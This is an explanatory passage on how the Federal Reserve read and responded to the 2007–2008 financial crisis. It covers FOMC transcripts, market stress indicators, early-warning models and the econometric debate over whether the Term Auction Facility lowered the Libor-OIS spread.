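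At the start of the transcript, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*, Dudley reports that share prices had fallen by more than 4 percent around the world. Foreign banks were so short of dollars that they were paying 6.44 percent for overnight loans, when the Federal Reserve's target was 2 percent. Dudley had put $70 billion into the market on Monday and $50 billion more that morning. Crane Data quotes his warning that investors now saw the debt of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs as much riskier than on Sunday. It adds that officials wrongly thought AIG was a bigger threat to money market funds than Lehman. The Reserve Primary Fund disclosed its losses on Lehman's debt the day of the meeting.

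In the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee September 16, 2008 Presentation Materials* (2008), the staff had also compared the current round of rate cuts with the two before it. The table shows how many percentage points each interest rate changed in each round. Libor is the rate banks charge one another for loans of a fixed length.

| Interest rate | 1989–1992 | 2001–2002 | 2007–2008 |
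|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's main rate | −6.75 | −5.25 | −3.25 |
| Three-month Libor | −6.94 | −5.29 | −2.54 |
| 30-year mortgages | −3.01 | −1.52 | −0.76 |
| Bonds of medium-grade companies | −1.99 | −0.66 | +0.52 |

After a year of interest rate cuts, medium-grade companies were paying half a percentage point more to borrow than when the cuts began. These are month-end figures, so they do not include any effect of Lehman's failure. The Committee therefore had evidence that its main tool was not reaching many of the people it was meant to help.

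Rosengren was the only person at the meeting to call for a rate cut, according to The Irish Times' *Records show Fed on edge during darkest days of 2008 crisis*. He expected many firms to face higher borrowing costs after the turmoil and wanted to offset them. "This is already a historic week, and the week has just begun," he said. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008) show that he was not a voting member that year, so his call does not appear as a dissent. All the voting members chose to hold the rate at 2 percent. The staff had also drafted a statement announcing a rise, but this is less damning than it looks, because they had offered the same three choices in August 2007.

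Journalists who read the transcript disagreed about why the Committee waited. The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed’s struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (2014) says policymakers "hadn't yet grasped the scope of the financial storm". Slate's *New Documents Show How the Fed Blew It at the Start* (2014) says members knew the data favoured a cut and chose not to make one. Both accounts could be right, since a member could see that the economy was weakening, worry about inflation, and want a few days to learn what Lehman's failure would do, without realising how little time there was. Investors had not expected a quick cut either; on 11 September, options prices implied that the rate would most likely still be 2 percent after the October meeting.

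The vote is good evidence of what members believed, but holding the rate probably did little damage. The blog New Monetarism (2014) argues that the Committee's rate decisions hardly affected the crisis in most of 2008, and the staff's table is consistent with that. Two other measures mattered more than a quarter-point cut would have. Bernanke asked at the same meeting for authority to lend dollars to foreign central banks, preferably without limit, and the Federal Reserve agreed that day to lend $85 billion to AIG.

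Members also disagreed about whether to rescue firms. Rosengren called letting Lehman fail "a calculated bet" and thought it was too soon to know if it had been right, according to Carrier Management (2014). In another 2008 exchange, Bernanke asked Lacker at what stage, if any, the government would have to spend money. Lacker wanted to let failing banks fail and leave the FDIC to deal with the consequences, and Thomas Hoenig of the Kansas City Fed agreed. American Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows* reports that on 16 September Bernanke thought governments should set terms before a crisis starts for rescuing important firms. These were objections of principle, so better data on Lehman's losses would not have resolved them.

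Three months later the Committee was asking whether a trillion dollars of bond purchases would be enough. Michael Gapen, a former staff member, recalled in Treasury & Risk's *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (2014) that members had been debating whether to move the rate by a quarter point before they felt the effects of Lehman's failure.

### Why they misread it

In *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008* (working paper 2014, revised version published 2017), Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz blame the failure on macroeconomics, the study of growth, employment and inflation in the economy as a whole. They applied topic modelling, a statistical method, to transcripts of 72 Federal Reserve meetings from 2000 to 2008.

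A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, ignoring word order. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with their frequencies. Suppose "mortgage" makes up 5 percent of the words in a housing topic and 0.1 percent of the words in an inflation topic. In a document that is 30 percent housing and 70 percent inflation, "mortgage" should make up 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.57 percent of the words. The computer starts with the actual word counts and finds the topics and mixtures that fit them best. The researchers decide how many topics to look for, and name each one after reading its most common words.

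The three sociologists found that the language of macroeconomics consistently dominated the meetings, and that members discussed housing, subprime lending and complex securities separately and "never connected together" these topics. They argue that someone trained to think about total spending and inflation will see a fall in house prices as a loss of household wealth, and miss its effect on a bank that has borrowed against mortgage securities. The 2017 version, *Seeing Like the Fed*, emphasizes optimism more. Members tended to interpret disturbing facts favourably and treat them as exceptions.

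"Never" is too strong, because Dudley connected subprime loans, complex securities, commercial paper and bank lending in front of the whole Committee in September 2007. His explanation takes up about four pages of a 188-page transcript, so a topic model would barely detect it. But at the next step, Stockton had no model that could use what Dudley had said, and he lowered the growth forecast by an average of past errors. This supports a milder version of the sociologists' argument, in which members heard how the crisis worked but their decision-making procedure reduced it to a half-point cut in the growth forecast.

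The study also offers limited evidence about the delay, because only eight of its 72 meetings fell between the freeze and Lehman's bankruptcy. It seems to leave out emergency calls such as the one on 10 August, since the Committee's eight scheduled meetings a year account for all 72. Its evidence is mostly about why officials missed the build-up of risk before August 2007.

Golub, Kaya and Reay counted how often particular terms came up in the transcripts from 2004 to 2008. The names of the securities at the centre of the crisis were rare, but the researchers think officials knew of possible trouble and were not very concerned, because they believed that the Federal Reserve could clean up after a bubble burst. It had done so after the stock market crash of 1987 and the turmoil of 1998.

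A low word count could mean that officials were ignorant, unconcerned or discussing the subject elsewhere. The Committee's job is to set interest rates, and Fisher received a written briefing that analyzed how much more the largest banks could take onto their balance sheets. A count of words spoken in the meeting would miss almost all of that briefing. But the briefing was more reassuring than the discussion, so the transcripts do not leave out a more accurate view of the banks. What officials did after August 2007 fits the clean-up theory better than plain ignorance. They lent cash within a day and had cut rates by more than three points by the end of April 2008, as if they expected the usual methods to work again. The theory also helps explain why they stopped there, since the earlier clean-ups had not required public money for the country's largest banks.

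Abolafia read the transcripts from August 2007 to December 2008 closely, following how members tried to work out what was happening from one meeting to the next. He argues that the Committee relied on familiar signs, theories and past cases, which helped with familiar problems but got in the way when the problem was new. He emphasizes the belief that markets correct themselves, which a university summary of his book describes as a source of both doubts and decisions. Bernanke's hope on 10 August that cash would let the market do its own repricing is an example. Unlike word counts, close reading can follow the reasoning in an argument like Dudley's. But the reader chooses which passages to quote and already knows how the crisis ended, so remarks that turned out to be foolish attract more attention than sensible ones that led nowhere.

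None of the three studies compares the Committee with a similar group from another profession, and such a group probably would not have done better. The bankers who made and sold mortgage securities understood them far better than most macroeconomists, yet their firms kept large amounts of them. Fisher was a former fund manager, and his main worry on 10 August was moral hazard. Yellen and Rosengren, on the other hand, were economists, and so were Greenlaw and colleagues, who worked out how mortgage losses would shrink credit. The Federal Reserve needed more of that work in its forecasts, and economists could do it.

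### What happened outside the meetings

Harvey Rosenblum of the Dallas Fed, who sat in on most of the Committee's crisis meetings, warns in a review of Abolafia's book that the transcripts leave out many of the decisions that mattered (Rosenblum 2021, *Mitchel Y. Abolafia*). Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson decided what to do about Lehman with other regulators and about twenty heads of banks, over a weekend when the Committee was not in session. Bernanke and the other governors decided on emergency loans under Section 13(3), so the regional presidents did not discuss them as a committee.

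The transcripts show far more about what the presidents of the regional banks believed than about what Bernanke and Geithner thought of particular firms. Those two had the most information and the most power to act on it, but also the most reason to keep quiet in a room of sixty people. By Rosenblum's account, Bernanke accepted in March 2008, when Bear Stearns nearly failed, that the Federal Reserve might have to do whatever it took. Many of the others needed more than a year to accept this.

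Yet Rosenblum agrees with much of the criticism. He writes that the Federal Reserve's research had split into compartments, one for the real economy and several for finance, and that staff had become too specialised to imagine trouble spreading from one to another. They thought of contagion as an unlikely event that they could insure against by cutting interest rates. He also criticises his own "sluggish learning", which makes his account more convincing than one written to defend a record, although he was writing twelve years later, with hindsight.

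He also links the misreading to the decision to let Lehman fail. Lehman went bankrupt six months after Bear Stearns nearly collapsed, but the Federal Reserve had not studied how a Lehman bankruptcy would affect the rest of the financial system. When Paulson said that he did not want to be remembered as "Mr. Bailout", Federal Reserve officials had no analysis to change his mind.

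## What market prices signalled, and when

Officials could also watch market prices, which change by the minute and are set by traders with money at stake. If those prices showed by early 2008 that large banks might fail, officials were slow to recognise a danger that traders had already seen. Waiting is easier to defend if prices showed only that markets were disrupted.

### Subprime securities

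Mortgage securities rarely traded in public. In January 2006 a group of dealer banks launched the ABX, a family of indices that track the cost of insuring subprime securities against default. Each index covers 20 securities issued in the same half-year with the same original rating. Traders quote it as a price out of 100. They start from 100, add today's value of the insurance premiums still to come, and subtract today's value of the payouts they expect (Fender and Scheicher 2008, *The ABX*). Ignoring premiums, if traders expect 10 of the 20 securities to become worthless immediately, the price is 50.

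The table gives prices for securities issued in the first half of 2006.

| Original rating | 1 June 2007 | 31 December 2007 | 30 June 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 99.6 | 86.8 | 69.3 |
| AA | 99.5 | 62.2 | 20.5 |
| A | 96.2 | 39.5 | 9.3 |
| BBB | 82.7 | 20.5 | 5.5 |
| BBB− | 73.1 | 19.3 | 5.2 |

The lower slices gave the earliest warning. Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, track the yearly cost of insuring BBB slices from the previous half-year's securities. It started 2007 at 153 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), reached 552 by 1 March, and stood at 1,738 by the end of July, before banks' own borrowing costs had moved much. But the rise warned of subprime losses, which officials already expected. A fall in the price of the AAA slices would have worried them more, because banks held those slices and borrowed against them. Ten weeks before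 the freeze, the AAA slices still traded at almost full price.

By June 2008 the index price for AAA slices was 69.3, a loss of about 31 percent. AAA slices made up about 80 percent of a typical pool, so if all of them had lost that much, investors would have lost about a quarter of the money in these pools, before counting losses on the lower-rated slices. This overstates the loss because the index covers AAA slices that are riskier than most.

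Fender and Scheicher also doubted that the price forecast losses well. They compared daily price changes with measures of housing, interest rates, market liquidity and investors' appetite for risk, which together explained only about 20 percent of the variation. After 9 August 2007, liquidity and risk appetite became more important for the AAA and AA indices and less important for the lowest-rated slices. The collapse of the BBB− slices therefore mostly reflected expected defaults, while the AAA price also reflected investors' reluctance to hold such assets. A price that was too low could still hurt a bank. UBS reportedly used the ABX as a guide when it wrote down its subprime holdings by $10 billion in December 2007.

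### Loans between banks

The most widely watched measure of trust between banks was the Libor-OIS spread. To set Libor for dollar loans, sixteen large banks reported each morning the interest rate they would pay to borrow from other banks without collateral. The compilers dropped the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the rest.

A three-month rate also depends on where overnight rates are expected to go, so economists subtract the rate on an overnight index swap (OIS). One side of the swap pays a fixed rate for three months and the other pays the average overnight rate over the same period, so the fixed rate is close to what traders expect that average to be. Neither side lends the other any money, so neither loses much if the other fails.

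Suppose a bank lends $10 million for three months at Libor. It raises the money by borrowing overnight, renews that loan each day, and uses a swap to fix its borrowing cost at the OIS rate. Its profit is the spread between Libor and OIS. In the first half of 2007 the spread averaged 8 basis points, or $2,000 on this loan. If it rose much above that, other banks would normally make the same trade and push it back down.

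In August 2007 they stopped doing so. The figures below come from Gorton and Metrick and from Taylor and Williams (2009).

| Date | Three-month Libor-OIS spread, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Average, December 2001 to 8 August 2007 | 11 |
| 26 July 2007 | 13 |
| 9 August 2007 | 40 |
| 10 September 2007 | 96 |
| Early December 2007 | just over 100 |
| First half of 2008 | mostly 30 to 90 |
| Average, 9 August 2007 to 8 August 2008 | 67 |
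| 10 October 2008 | about 360 |

At 67 basis points, the bank in the example would earn $16,750. If it turns that down, it must fear that the borrower will not repay or that it will need the cash itself, and economists disagree about how much each fear mattered. If fear of default were the only reason, and lenders recovered 40 percent when a bank failed, the $16,750 would offset the possible loss of $6 million at about a 1 in 360 chance of failure within three months. For sixteen equally risky banks over a whole year, that implies about a one in six chance that at least one fails, if the failures are independent. The true odds were lower, since lenders also charge for uncertainty and for tying up cash, but even half that chance should worry a central bank.

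Taylor and Williams called the year's average "a 17-sigma event" because 67 is about 17 times 4, the standard deviation of the spread before the freeze. The rise from 11 to 67 is 14 standard deviations. Neither figure can be turned into a usable probability, because nearly six calm years were a poor guide to how the spread would behave in a panic.

A fall in the spread also wrongly suggested that the strain was easing. In mid-February 2008 Mishkin noted that the one-month spread had fallen from over 100 basis points to under 30, and said that the TAF may have helped. The spread soon widened again, and Bear Stearns nearly failed in March.

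The older TED spread is three-month Libor minus the yield on three-month Treasury bills. It rose from about 0.5 percentage points in the first half of 2007 to more than 2 that August and more than 4.5 in October 2008. It is harder to interpret because it widens both when banks look risky and when nervous investors rush to buy Treasury bills.

Credit default swaps measure the fear of default more directly. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if a named company defaults on its bonds. The median premium for the banks that set Libor rose in the summer of 2007, jumped in March 2008, fell after JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns, then climbed again. A chart in *A Black Swan in the Money Market* (Taylor and Williams, 2008) shows that the premiums for Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo moved closely together. So investors were worried about big banks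 in general more than about any one of them.

The cost of insuring debt did rise sharply for some firms, though. Gorton and Metrick report that insuring the debt of Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender that failed in September 2008, cost an average of 35 basis points in the first half of 2007 and 189 in the second. For Countrywide, perhaps the largest subprime lender, the premium reached 1,088 basis points in late 2007.

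### Loans against collateral

According to Kacperczyk and Schnabl, asset-backed commercial paper made up more than half of the $1.97 trillion commercial paper market in January 2007 and was a larger market than US Treasury bills. The amount of asset-backed paper outstanding fell by $190 billion in August 2007 and by another $160 billion by the end of the year.

In *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis*, Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2009) examined almost 700,000 transactions to find out how many issuers had lost their lenders. They counted an issuer as suffering a run if it sold no new paper in a week when at least a tenth of its debt fell due. About 30 percent of issuers met this test within weeks of the freeze, and nearly 40 percent did at the end of the year. At first investors pulled out partly without regard to what an issuer owned, though runs were more likely at issuers that seemed exposed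 to subprime loans or had weak promises of support from their banks. Few issuers that lost their lenders ever sold paper again, so much of this market closed for good within a few months.

Repo lenders protect themselves by lending less than the collateral is worth. If a bank can borrow only $80 against a $100 bond, the "haircut" is 20 percent. The average haircut that Gorton and Metrick calculated, excluding Treasury securities, was zero in the first half of 2007, 3.9 percent in the second half, and nearly 50 percent at its peak in late 2008. Even the rise from zero to 3.9 percent could strain a firm. One with $100 of assets, $2.50 of capital and half its assets financed through repo would have to find $1.95 elsewhere.

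The average is rough because it gives nine kinds of collateral equal weight, and nobody has data on how much borrowing each kind supported. In 2008 the average haircut was 68 percent on subprime securities and others without a market price, but less than 1 percent on highly rated corporate bonds, so different weights would give a very different average. ICMA, a trade body for the capital markets, says the calibration has "fundamental flaws". Haircuts also measure only the terms of the loans, not how much lending stopped.

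### Calm in other markets

On 9 October 2007, two months after the freeze, the S&P 500 index of American shares closed at a record high. The VIX, which measures how much investors expect share prices to swing, averaged 13 in the first half of 2007 and 22 in the second, then passed 80 in late 2008. Investors still trusted highly rated consumer debt in late 2007, when AAA securities backed by car loans paid on average about 0.2 percentage points more than Libor. During the 2008 panic, they paid as much as 5 points more.

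Many prices were still reassuring days before Lehman failed. The day after the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the S&P 500 rose about 2 percent and bank shares nearly 4 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Alternatives* (2008), a staff briefing of 11 September. Broad share indices were about where they had been in early August. Futures traders expected the Federal Reserve's main rate to rise to about 3 percent by the end of 2010, but by then it was close to zero.

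The S&P 500's record high was weak evidence that the banks were safe, because most companies in the index were not banks and the rate cut of September 2007 had helped their shares. But the record made the most pessimistic interpretation of the credit markets harder to accept.

### Earlier scares

Officials had also seen several financial scares pass. In October 1987 American share prices fell by more than 20 percent in a day, but the Federal Reserve supplied cash and no recession followed. In 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt and Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund, nearly collapsed. The fund's lenders put in $3.6 billion, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate three times, and the economy grew strongly the next year.

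Short-term lenders had panicked before without causing a banking crisis. In 1970 the railway company Penn Central defaulted on about $80 million of commercial paper, and investors refused to renew the paper of unrelated companies, which had to turn to their banks for cash. Covitz and colleagues cite reports of another such run after the energy company Enron failed in 2001.

When the FOMC met on 7 August 2007, its members had recently seen a similar market scare fade within weeks. Federal Reserve staff had given them tables for the meeting that compared the current turmoil with a brief fall in markets that began on 27 February. Frightened investors tend to sell shares and buy Treasury securities, so share prices and Treasury yields fall together. The correlation between daily changes in share prices and two-year Treasury yields was 0.84 from late February to 20 March, dropped to about zero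 until early July, and was back up to 0.75 by the beginning of August.

Japan in the late 1990s would have been a better comparison than 1987, because the trouble was in the banks themselves and it lasted. It was also a less comforting one, since several large Japanese banks failed or needed public money. Japanese banks had to pay much more than foreign banks to borrow from one another, and Taylor and Williams compare this extra cost with what happened in New York and London after August 2007. However, nobody could compare the Libor-OIS spread itself with 1987 or 1998, since Taylor and Williams's three-month OIS data start in December 2001.

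### False reports and hindsight

Libor was only as reliable as the borrowing costs that banks reported. In 2012 Barclays admitted to American and British regulators that it had understated its borrowing costs during the crisis to avoid looking weak. It paid about $450 million to settle this and other charges of manipulating the rate. UBS and the Royal Bank of Scotland also later paid large penalties for manipulation.

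One bank reporting too low a rate has little effect on Libor, because the compilers drop the highest and lowest figures before averaging. But if all sixteen banks report rates 10 basis points too low, Libor is too low by the same amount. Taylor and Williams compared Libor with the rates banks paid on certificates of deposit, which many lenders other than banks buy. The two moved closely together during the crisis, so Libor's jump in August 2007 was real. But from March 2008 Libor tended to be below other rates for similar loans, so the calm after the Bear Stearns rescue may have been partly false.

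Hindsight can also distort how these prices are read. After the crisis, economists built stress indices that combine many prices into one number, usually by converting each price into standard deviations from its average. The result depends heavily on which years they use to calculate the average and standard deviation. Measured against the years before the freeze, a Libor-OIS spread of 67 basis points was 14 standard deviations above average. From January 2007 to January 2009, the spread averaged 72 basis points with a standard deviation of 68, so 67 was slightly below average for that period.

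Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, avoid much of this problem by recalculating their indices each month from past data only. But they chose the variables after 2008. Someone who already knows that repo and interbank rates jumped in the crisis will naturally include them, and the index will then appear to detect the crisis.

### How often such warnings are right

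Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tried to forecast how bad conditions could get in the American money, foreign exchange and Treasury markets up to a year ahead. They first used ordinary statistical models. One with 44 predictors fitted past data better than a simple model based only on earlier market conditions, but it did worse on new data. Its error was 18 percent larger for the Treasury market a year ahead.

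They then tried random forests, a machine learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They scored forecasts with a measure that penalises some mistakes more than others. Suppose a model predicts a 90 percent chance that stress will be no higher than 1. If stress turns out to be 2, the penalty is 0.9, and if it turns out to be 0, the penalty is only 0.1. The penalty for underestimating stress here is nine times the penalty for overestimating it by the same amount. For foreign exchange three months ahead, the random forest's penalty was 27 percent lower than the simple model's. It also did better in money markets, but not significantly better for Treasury securities.

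This is real progress, but the researchers measured the 27 percent improvement in average penalties. They did not count correct and false alarms, so the figure does not mean that the model would have caught 27 percent more crises. They also did not test the model on the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Their data start in 2003 and they trained each model on seven years, so their first forecasts beyond the training data came in about 2010.

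Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, trained a neural network on more than a hundred daily indicators to predict unusual gaps between exchange rates. On new data from 2021 to 2024, the network raised alarms up to 60 business days before trouble, including the American bank failures of March 2023. Four years contain too few crises to show how reliable it is, and these successes don't show how often it raised false alarms. The researchers call predicting market stress "a largely elusive goal".

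Forecasts of banking crises have a mixed record. Gelos, who worked on the neural network, cites three studies in slides reviewing the field: one in which machine learning did poorly at predicting banking crises, and two with better results for financial crises defined more broadly. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) at the London School of Economics says older warning models often have high false positive rates.

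False alarms are hard to avoid because crises are rare. Suppose a crisis begins in 1 percent of quarters, and an indicator catches 80 percent of them but also goes off in 10 percent of calm quarters. In 1,000 quarters it gives 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 7 percent of its alarms are right. An official using such an indicator should not treat one jump in a spread as proof of a coming crisis, but an alarm that lasts for months across several markets is much stronger evidence.

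### What officials could see before Lehman failed

The ABX, the Libor-OIS spread and credit default swap premiums were available daily, and the Federal Reserve published the amount of commercial paper outstanding weekly. The repo haircut average, the count of runs on commercial paper issuers and the composite stress indices became available only afterwards.

In August 2007, the available prices showed large subprime losses and a sudden loss of trust between banks, but this could still have been a disturbance like the one in 1998. That was harder to believe by the end of the year, because the Libor-OIS spread had reached a new high in December and the commercial paper market was still shrinking. In March 2008, investors were paying much more to insure the debt of most large banks. By then, prices showed danger and gave officials good reason to check whether those banks had enough capital.

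The prices did not show how much capital was missing, or when a panic would come. In early summer 2008 the Libor-OIS spread, which reflects what banks charge one another for the risk of a loan, was steady and no higher than in the previous autumn. On 11 September, four days before Lehman's bankruptcy, the staff told the FOMC that premiums for insuring large banks' junior debt were back at levels last seen in March, when the Federal Reserve had contained the trouble at Bear Stearns. They also reported that the six-month and one-year Libor-OIS spreads had reached record levels.

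## Statistical tests of whether banks lacked cash or capital

By early 2008 banks were charging one another far more for three-month loans than they had before the freeze, either because they were hoarding cash or because they feared that borrowers would default. The cause mattered because emergency loans can get a bank through a cash shortage, but an insolvent bank needs new capital or has to be closed.

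The Federal Reserve's main new measure in the winter of 2007–08, the Term Auction Facility (TAF), was meant to relieve a shortage of cash. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, Taylor and Williams, economists at Stanford University and the San Francisco Fed, argued in a paper that banks mostly feared other banks would default and that the auctions had not helped. Researchers at the New York Fed published a reply in May. Officials therefore had a serious challenge to their view that banks lacked cash while there was still time to act on it.

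### Why the Federal Reserve held auctions

The Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral through its discount window. Since 2003 sound banks had been able to borrow there with no questions asked, but few did so in the autumn of 2007. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) attributes this to stigma, the fear that depositors or creditors would learn of a loan and take it as a sign of weakness. The Federal Reserve publishes weekly lending totals for each of its districts, so a large loan outside New York could point to a particular bank. The financial press also reported on 20 August 2007 that Deutsche Bank had used the window on the previous business day. A bank that avoids the window because of stigma may have to sell assets at poor prices instead.

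The Federal Reserve designed the TAF to get around this. It announced how much it would lend, and banks phoned in bids naming an amount and an interest rate. The Fed accepted the highest rates first and worked down until the money ran out, and every winner paid the lowest accepted rate. No bank could take more than a tenth of the total, so a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners. The money arrived three days later, so a bid did not suggest that a bank was desperate for cash that day.

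| Auction date | Amount offered | Rate winners paid | Bids per dollar offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2007 | $20 billion | 4.65% | $3.08 |
| 20 December 2007 | $20 billion | 4.67% | $2.88 |
| 14 January 2008 | $30 billion | 3.95% | $1.85 |
| 28 January 2008 | $30 billion | 3.12% | $1.25 |
| 11 February 2008 | $30 billion | 3.01% | $1.95 |
| 25 February 2008 | $30 billion | 3.08% | $2.27 |

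These six auctions offered $160 billion in all. The loans lasted four or five weeks and new loans replaced old ones, so banks never owed more than $60 billion at once. The Federal Reserve sold government securities to offset the loans, because extra cash would have pushed the overnight rate below its target. The TAF therefore moved cash towards the banks that bid for it without increasing the total amount of cash in the banking system.

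The bids show how strong the stigma was. A bank could borrow at the discount window against the same collateral and repay early if rates fell, so without stigma it had no reason to bid above the discount rate. Armantier and colleagues found that 56 percent of bids between December 2007 and September 2008 were above that rate, by an average of 44 basis points. Just after Lehman's bankruptcy, the average gap was 143 basis points. On 21 April 2008, the winners paid 2.87 percent when the discount rate was 2.5 percent. *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) reports that the stigma outlasted the crisis.

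So the TAF solved a real problem. Its popularity is weak evidence of whether the bidders were solvent, though, since an insolvent bank wants cash at least as much as a sound one. The Federal Reserve admitted only banks it judged to be sound, but Taylor and Williams's argument cast doubt on that judgement.

### The case that banks feared default

The Libor-OIS spread leaves out expected overnight rates, so it mainly reflects default risk (the credit premium) and the value of ready cash (the liquidity premium).

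Taylor and Williams started from a standard model of interest rates, in which traders compete away any easy profit and only expected overnight rates and risk affect the price of a loan. An auction of secured loans changes neither, so it should not change the spread. To test this, they needed a measure of default risk that did not come from the spread itself, and they tried three.

One measure of bank credit risk was the median premium on credit default swaps for 15 of the 16 banks that set Libor. Another was the gap between Libor for yen loans and Tibor, its Tokyo equivalent. The banks that set Tibor were mostly Japanese and had lost less on American mortgages, so the gap should reflect the extra risk of lending to American and European banks. A third was the gap between Libor and the rate on repo loans backed by Treasury securities. A lender holding good collateral loses little if the borrower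 fails, so this gap should also reflect default risk.

They then ran a regression, which finds the weights that let some variables best predict another:

spread = a + b × default risk + c × auction + error

The auction variable is 1 on the day of a TAF auction and 0 on other days. Taylor and Williams added similar variables for each of the next four days, in case the effect took time. If fear of default raised the spread, b should be positive. If the auctions lowered the spread, the auction weights should have a negative sum.

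The tests used daily data from January 2007 to 8 August 2008. When swap premiums rose by one percentage point, banks' borrowing costs rose by 0.56 to 0.69 points relative to the swap rate, depending on which borrowing rate the test used. The sum of the auction weights was positive in some versions of the test and negative in others, but none of the negative sums were statistically significant.

They also cited the close match between Libor and the rates on certificates of deposit as evidence that banks were not merely hoarding cash. If hoarding had been the only problem, a sound bank could have borrowed cheaply from the other lenders who buy these certificates.

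This argument is good but not conclusive, because lenders other than banks, such as money market funds that expect withdrawals, may also want ready cash in a crisis. The comparison with repo is weaker than it looks because Libor appears in both the spread and the risk measure. If hoarding pushes Libor up, both will rise even if nobody fears a default. The swap premiums do not have this flaw, and they explained about half of the variation in the Libor-OIS spread, compared with 84 percent for the repo measure.

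### The reply from the New York Fed

*The Effect of the Term Auction Facility on the London Interbank Offered Rate* (McAndrews, Sarkar and Wang, 2008) argued that Taylor and Williams's regression would miss any lasting effect because it compared the level of the spread on auction days with its level on other days.

Suppose, for example, that growing strain adds 4 basis points to the spread every day, and that a single auction on day 4 permanently lowers it by 4 basis points.

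| Day | Spread without the auction | Spread with the auction | Change from the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | +4 |
| 3 | 68 | 68 | +4 |
| 4 (auction) | 72 | 68 | 0 |
| 5 | 76 | 72 | +4 |
| 6 | 80 | 76 | +4 |

The spread is 68 on day 4, the day of the auction, and averages 68 on the other five days, so comparing levels shows no effect. The spread rose by 4 on each of the other days but did not change on day 4, so comparing daily changes correctly shows that the auction left the spread 4 lower than it would otherwise have been.

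McAndrews and colleagues also objected that the Libor-OIS spread appears to have a unit root. The correlation between one day's spread and the next day's was 0.99. A series with a unit root starts each day from the previous day's value and adds a new random movement, with no tendency to return to an average. A gambler's total winnings behave this way, because an early lucky streak raises the total from then on. If two gamblers at different tables both drift upwards for a while, a regression could suggest that one's luck explains the other's. The usual significance tests are unreliable for such series because they treat each day as largely new information. Using daily changes in the spread removes the problem, since those changes are close to independent.

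To check their argument, McAndrews and colleagues simulated 100,000 series in which one TAF event permanently lowered the spread by 2 basis points. A regression like Taylor and Williams's estimated the effect at 1.34 basis points on average, and the estimate was statistically significant in only 5 percent of the simulations, about the rate expected from chance alone. A regression on daily changes gave the correct estimate on average, but the effect was significant in only about 10 percent of the simulations. A fall of 2 basis points is hard to detect when the spread often moves by 4 or 5 in a day.

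The real data contain many more TAF events, which makes an effect easier to detect. Using daily changes from January 2007 to late April 2008, *Did the Fed's Term Auction Facility Work?* (McAndrews, Sarkar and Wang, 2011) found that the spread fell by about 2 basis points on days when the Federal Reserve held an auction, set its terms, reported the result or announced a change to the programme. Announcements lowered it by about 6 basis points each. The paper suggests that the promise of more auctions reassured banks that they could get cash later, so they had less need to hoard it.

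Two basis points is a small effect, but there were 28 such days, plus one on which the European Central Bank said it would sit out the February auctions. If every effect lasted, they would add up to about 54 basis points, more than half of the spread's December peak. The researchers found no sign of a reversal in the next two days, but that is weak evidence that the effects lasted for months.

Taylor and Williams repeated the test on daily changes in their 2009 article. They found a similar effect on Libor, but no significant effect of announcements on the rates for certificates of deposit or other loans between banks. The effect of the auctions themselves disappeared when they also counted the days on which banks received the money. They had already warned in *Further Results on a Black Swan in the Money Market* (2008) that banks might be understating their borrowing costs to the compilers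 of Libor. McAndrews and colleagues answer that steady understatement would affect the level of Libor but hardly its daily changes.

The New York Fed economists are right about the unit root, and it weakens both of Taylor and Williams's findings. When Taylor and Williams allowed for the spread's persistence, their estimate of the effect of swap premiums on the Libor spread fell from 0.56 to 0.15. But lenders may come to doubt a bank slowly, over months of bad news about mortgages, and a test based on daily changes will miss much of this. The correlation between the spread and swap premiums was 0.72 in levels and only 0.22 in daily changes.

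### Later estimates

*The Term Auction Facility's Effectiveness in the Financial Crisis of 2007–09* (Wu, 2010) took a simpler approach, comparing the whole period after 12 December 2007, when the Federal Reserve announced the TAF, with the period before. After allowing for default risk, Wu found the spread was about 26 basis points lower with the TAF in place. In a broader version that used market volatility and mortgage risk instead of bank swap premiums, it was about 50 basis points lower. This method captures lasting effects, but it also attributes to the TAF the effects of everything else that changed after 12 December, including interest rate cuts of more than two percentage points by the end of April. In a similar comparison using data to early May 2008, Taylor and Williams obtained estimates ranging from a fall of 18 basis points to a rise of 12, none of them statistically significant.

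Wu also tested whether the TAF had lowered large banks' default risk, measured by their swap premiums, and found no effect. So even on an estimate favourable to the programme, the auctions made cash easier to get but did not make lenders think banks were less likely to fail.

The largest estimate came from Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch, who calculated that three-month Libor would have been 82 basis points higher without the TAF. Thornton (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Unconventional Monetary Policy*, traced this result to a rise in the yields on highly rated financial companies' bonds, relative to Libor, just after the TAF's announcement. The three economists had taken this rise as a sign that the TAF had made bank loans cheaper. Thornton thought investors had instead concluded that the crisis must be worse than they had supposed, because five central banks had announced emergency measures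 on the same day. Yields on industrial companies' bonds also rose relative to Libor, especially for lower-rated companies, which fits Thornton's explanation. If Thornton is right, even a modest lending programme can alarm investors, so officials considering a large one have reason to worry about how investors will react.

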